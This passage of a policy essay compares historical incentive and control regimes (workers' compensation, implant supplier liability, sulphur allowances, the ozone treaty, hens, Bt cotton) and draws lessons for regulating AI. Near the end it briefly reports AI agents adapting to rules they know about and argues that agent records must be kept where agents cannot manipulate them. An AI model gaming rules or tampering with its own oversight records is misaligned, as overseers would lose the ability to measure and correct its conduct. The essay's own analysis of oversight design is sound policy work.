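Companies have responded partly by changing their records. An employer whose premium depends on reported injuries saves as much by not reporting an injury as by preventing one. In 2006 Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues matched several databases of injuries and illnesses in Michigan and found that the main national survey, which relies on employers' logs, missed about 61% of cases. The figure rose to 68% when they allowed for cases missing from every database. Premiums explain only part of this, since workers may not know that their job caused an illness, and the survey is not used to set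 premiums. *The Wages of Irregular Tasks* (Makowsky and Bacon, 2023) reports a different form of evasion, in which companies insure employees under job titles that are safer than their actual work. When legislation raised the cost of insurance, workers received more extra pay for risking death in tasks outside their official duties. Viscusi and Moore's estimate is less exposed to such manipulation, because deaths are hard to leave out of the records.

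Workers' compensation has lasted more than a century, largely because the people who trigger it benefit. Injured workers file claims to receive money, and insurers lose money if they misjudge a company's risk. Employers gained protection from lawsuits and passed some of the cost on to non-union workers through lower wages.

The arithmetic of the small firms also applies to the insurance Weil would require for dangerous AI systems. Insurers could soon learn which developers' agents delete files or leak customers' data, because such accidents are common. But a developer whose systems have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year will almost certainly have a clean record for decades, and so will one whose systems carry a tenth of that risk. Insurers therefore cannot use developers' records to set premiums for catastrophes.

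### Lawsuits over medical implants

In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants began to break apart inside patients. Victims then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

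Other suppliers concluded that implants were not worth the risk. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and many of the rest demanded that buyers indemnify them and prove they had the insurance to do so.

A small model in Galasso and Luo's paper shows why raising the price was not enough. Let the highest price any buyer would pay be 1, and suppose that at price *p* a share 1 − *p* of buyers purchase. If each sale brings an expected liability cost of *l*, the supplier earns

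(*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*),

which is greatest at a price of (1 + *l*)/2. With no liability, the supplier charges 0.5 and sells to half the buyers. At *l* = 0.5 it charges 0.75 and sells to a quarter. Once *l* reaches 1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves. For the polymer companies leaving cost almost nothing, because sales for implants came to about 0.005% of their revenue from other industries.

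Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because their own failures might explain a decline. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which patenting of the remaining implants fell 36% relative to other devices. American implant makers also lost ground to foreign ones, which fits the explanation because foreign makers had easier access to other suppliers. Patents on polymers did not fall, even at DuPont. Of the four incentive cases, this one has the strongest evidence of a causal effect.

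In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered four to five years later but did not rise above its normal level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, not counting any injuries that fewer implants may have prevented.

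Lawsuits against manufacturers had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a large group of lawsuits, which lasted seven years on average, defendants became about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device of the kind in dispute. Their other products were unaffected, patenting did not slow, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were less likely to be involved in deaths and injuries. Liability therefore delayed products and made them safer when it fell on companies that could change the design, but it drove out suppliers that earned almost nothing from the product.

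Galasso and Luo say something similar could happen in AI, where large suppliers of general-purpose inputs sell to many start-ups that would go bankrupt if sued. The comparison fits chip makers and cloud companies best, because they are as far from the harmful conduct as DuPont was. A cloud company might stop serving medical start-ups if one lawsuit could cost it more than they all pay. But a company that trains a general-purpose model shaped the behaviour that caused the harm and can change it, so holding model developers liable is more likely to make products safer than holding their suppliers liable.

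### The two records side by side

The table covers this section's four cases and the five controls on what spreads.

| Case | What changed | Size of the effect, and how clear the cause is | How the target adapted | Who kept the rule, and why | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Antibiotics** | Doctors prescribed less of a drug | Resistance halved in Finland and rose in Britain; no region for comparison | Some resistant bacteria lost little or nothing when doctors used less | Doctors, who had other drugs that worked | Partial: a trait can outlast the pressure that produced it |
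| **Bt cotton** | Farmers had to plant some ordinary cotton | No resistance in Arizona, widespread in India; only three countries to compare | Resistant insects spread where refuges were missing | American seed companies, which could lose permission to sell; Indian farmers had little reason to comply | Poor for the biology, close for the farmers |
| **Laying hens** | Breeders ranked cages instead of single birds | Yearly deaths fell from 68% to 8.8%; a later trial supports the cause | Hens could not game the test, but gains shrank in crossbred birds | Breeders, who owned the birds and got more eggs | Close to the breeder scenario |
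| **Medicines** | Companies had to prove that a drug works | New compounds fell from 41.5 to 16.1 a year; economists dispute how much the law caused | Smaller firms gave up discovery | Officials who fear approving a harmful drug | Close for tests before release, but AI changes afterwards |
| **Bomb material** | States accepted inspection | Nine nuclear states today; alliances and lack of interest also explain this | Secret plants and withdrawal from the treaty | States that want to keep others from getting bombs | Good for chips, poor for copied weights |
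| **Sulphur dioxide** | Each ton required an allowance | Emissions fell 36% in 14 years; allowances account for about two-thirds of the early cuts | Plants switched coal; under earlier rules they built taller chimneys | A regulator with monitors, and companies holding valuable allowances, until a court intervened | Poor: nobody can meter risk |
| **Ozone** | Outsiders lost trade, and poorer members received money | CFC use fell by over 80% in a decade; few causal studies | Higher output before the talks, illegal production later | Governments and chemical companies that gained from membership | Good for chip supply, poor for detection |
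| **Work accidents** | Premiums followed a firm's record | Over 20% more deaths without the system, from one year's data | Firms under-reported injuries and misclassified jobs | Workers and insurers with money at stake | Good for frequent small harms |
| **Implants** | Suppliers faced lawsuits | Patents fell 36% relative to other devices; strong comparison groups | Suppliers left the market | Victims and their lawyers, until Congress intervened | Close for chips and cloud computing |

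Neither approach had larger effects than the other. Controls on what spreads produced both the most dramatic success, with Muir's hens, and the clearest failure, with Britain's restriction of sulfonamides. Incentives changed conduct in all four cases, but in the implant case companies left the market, which nobody had planned.

Evidence of cause is somewhat better for the incentive cases. Because companies keep accounts and file patents, researchers could separate the effects of railway rates from those of allowances, and could distinguish implants from other devices. Nobody could isolate the effect of the Finnish guidelines in this way. The trial of three lines of hens provides evidence as strong as any from the incentive cases, but it was an experiment in a breeder's sheds, not a national policy.

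The incentives were often meant to make people adapt, and regulated companies developed substitutes for CFCs and cheaper ways to cut sulphur. Adaptation by bacteria and bollworms brought no comparable benefit, so controls on spread had to work against it. But only the people in the incentive cases adapted in advance or falsified their records.

Incentives were also easier to enforce, because some of them pay the people who enforce them. An injured worker, for example, has a financial reason to file a claim. Controls on spread lasted when one party held the supply, as the breeders and seed companies did, but failed in India, where they depended on millions of farmers. Governments and courts could still end either kind of policy. Nationwide trading of sulphur allowances lost its legal basis 13 years after it began, while the rule that drug companies must prove a medicine works has lasted more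 than sixty years.

The precedents for controlling spread, such as medicines and laying hens, resemble AI more closely than the precedents for changing incentives, such as sulphur dioxide and CFCs. This is because sulphur dioxide and CFCs can be weighed.

### Mixed tools and surviving examples

Most of these cases combine control over what spreads with changes to incentives. American regulators protected Bt cotton by threatening the seed companies' sales, and the inspection of nuclear material depends on a treaty among competitors. The sulphur law let companies choose how to respond, but Congress fixed the total, much as a limit on chips would. The ozone treaty's trade rules penalized countries for staying out and also restricted their products. In the implant case, liability removed an input from a whole market without any inspector deciding to remove it.

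Published cases probably make both approaches look more successful than they are. Suppose twenty governments try a tool and it works in five. If writers study all five successes and only two of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 71% instead of 25%. People write about the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and seldom about treaties that too few countries signed to take effect. The distortion may be greater for incentives. Hospitals test bacteria for resistance whether or not a policy succeeds, so the British failure left good data, while a fine that nobody collected may leave none. Studying rules that lasted also makes enforcement look easier than it is, because it leaves out the rules that officials quietly abandoned.

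### Speed, reversal and learning

Cases in other fields moved slowly compared with AI. DuPont's lawsuits took ten years, and a developer that replaces its model every six months would go through twenty generations in that time. Rapid turnover helps controls on spread act quickly, because buyers and regulators have more occasions to choose, but it also speeds up evasion. Resistance in bollworms would need about 60 generations, or 15 to 20 years, to spread past a 5% refuge. Agents copied once a week would go through 60 generations in 14 months. AI does not inherit traits as moths do, but a regulator used to reviewing a rule every few years would be too slow to keep up with either the controls' effects or the evasion.

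The harms also differ in how far people can undo them. A power plant that switches to cleaner coal emits less sulphur immediately, although acidified lakes take much longer to recover. Members of the ozone treaty could tighten it several times because the damage built up over decades. Sulphur prices, insurance premiums and legal damages all allow some mistakes at first and correct them as losses appear. That is a sound way to handle AI agents that lose files or give bad advice. It cannot be the main protection against released model weights that nobody can recall, or against an attack that kills millions. In those cases, a test before release works better if it detects the danger.

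The last difference is whether the target can know about the rule it adapts to. Bollworms adapt without knowing that a refuge exists, while a power company reads the law and plans around it. AI systems can adapt either way, as the agents in the token market and in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation did, so a rule for AI has to withstand both kinds of adaptation at once.

The more robust precedents relied on measurements that the target could not easily manipulate. Monitors measured sulphur inside the chimney instead of in the air nearby, deaths were harder to hide than injuries, and Muir measured the output of the whole cage instead of each hen's eggs. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a record of what agents did for real customers, kept by someone other than the developer and stored where the agents could not access it.
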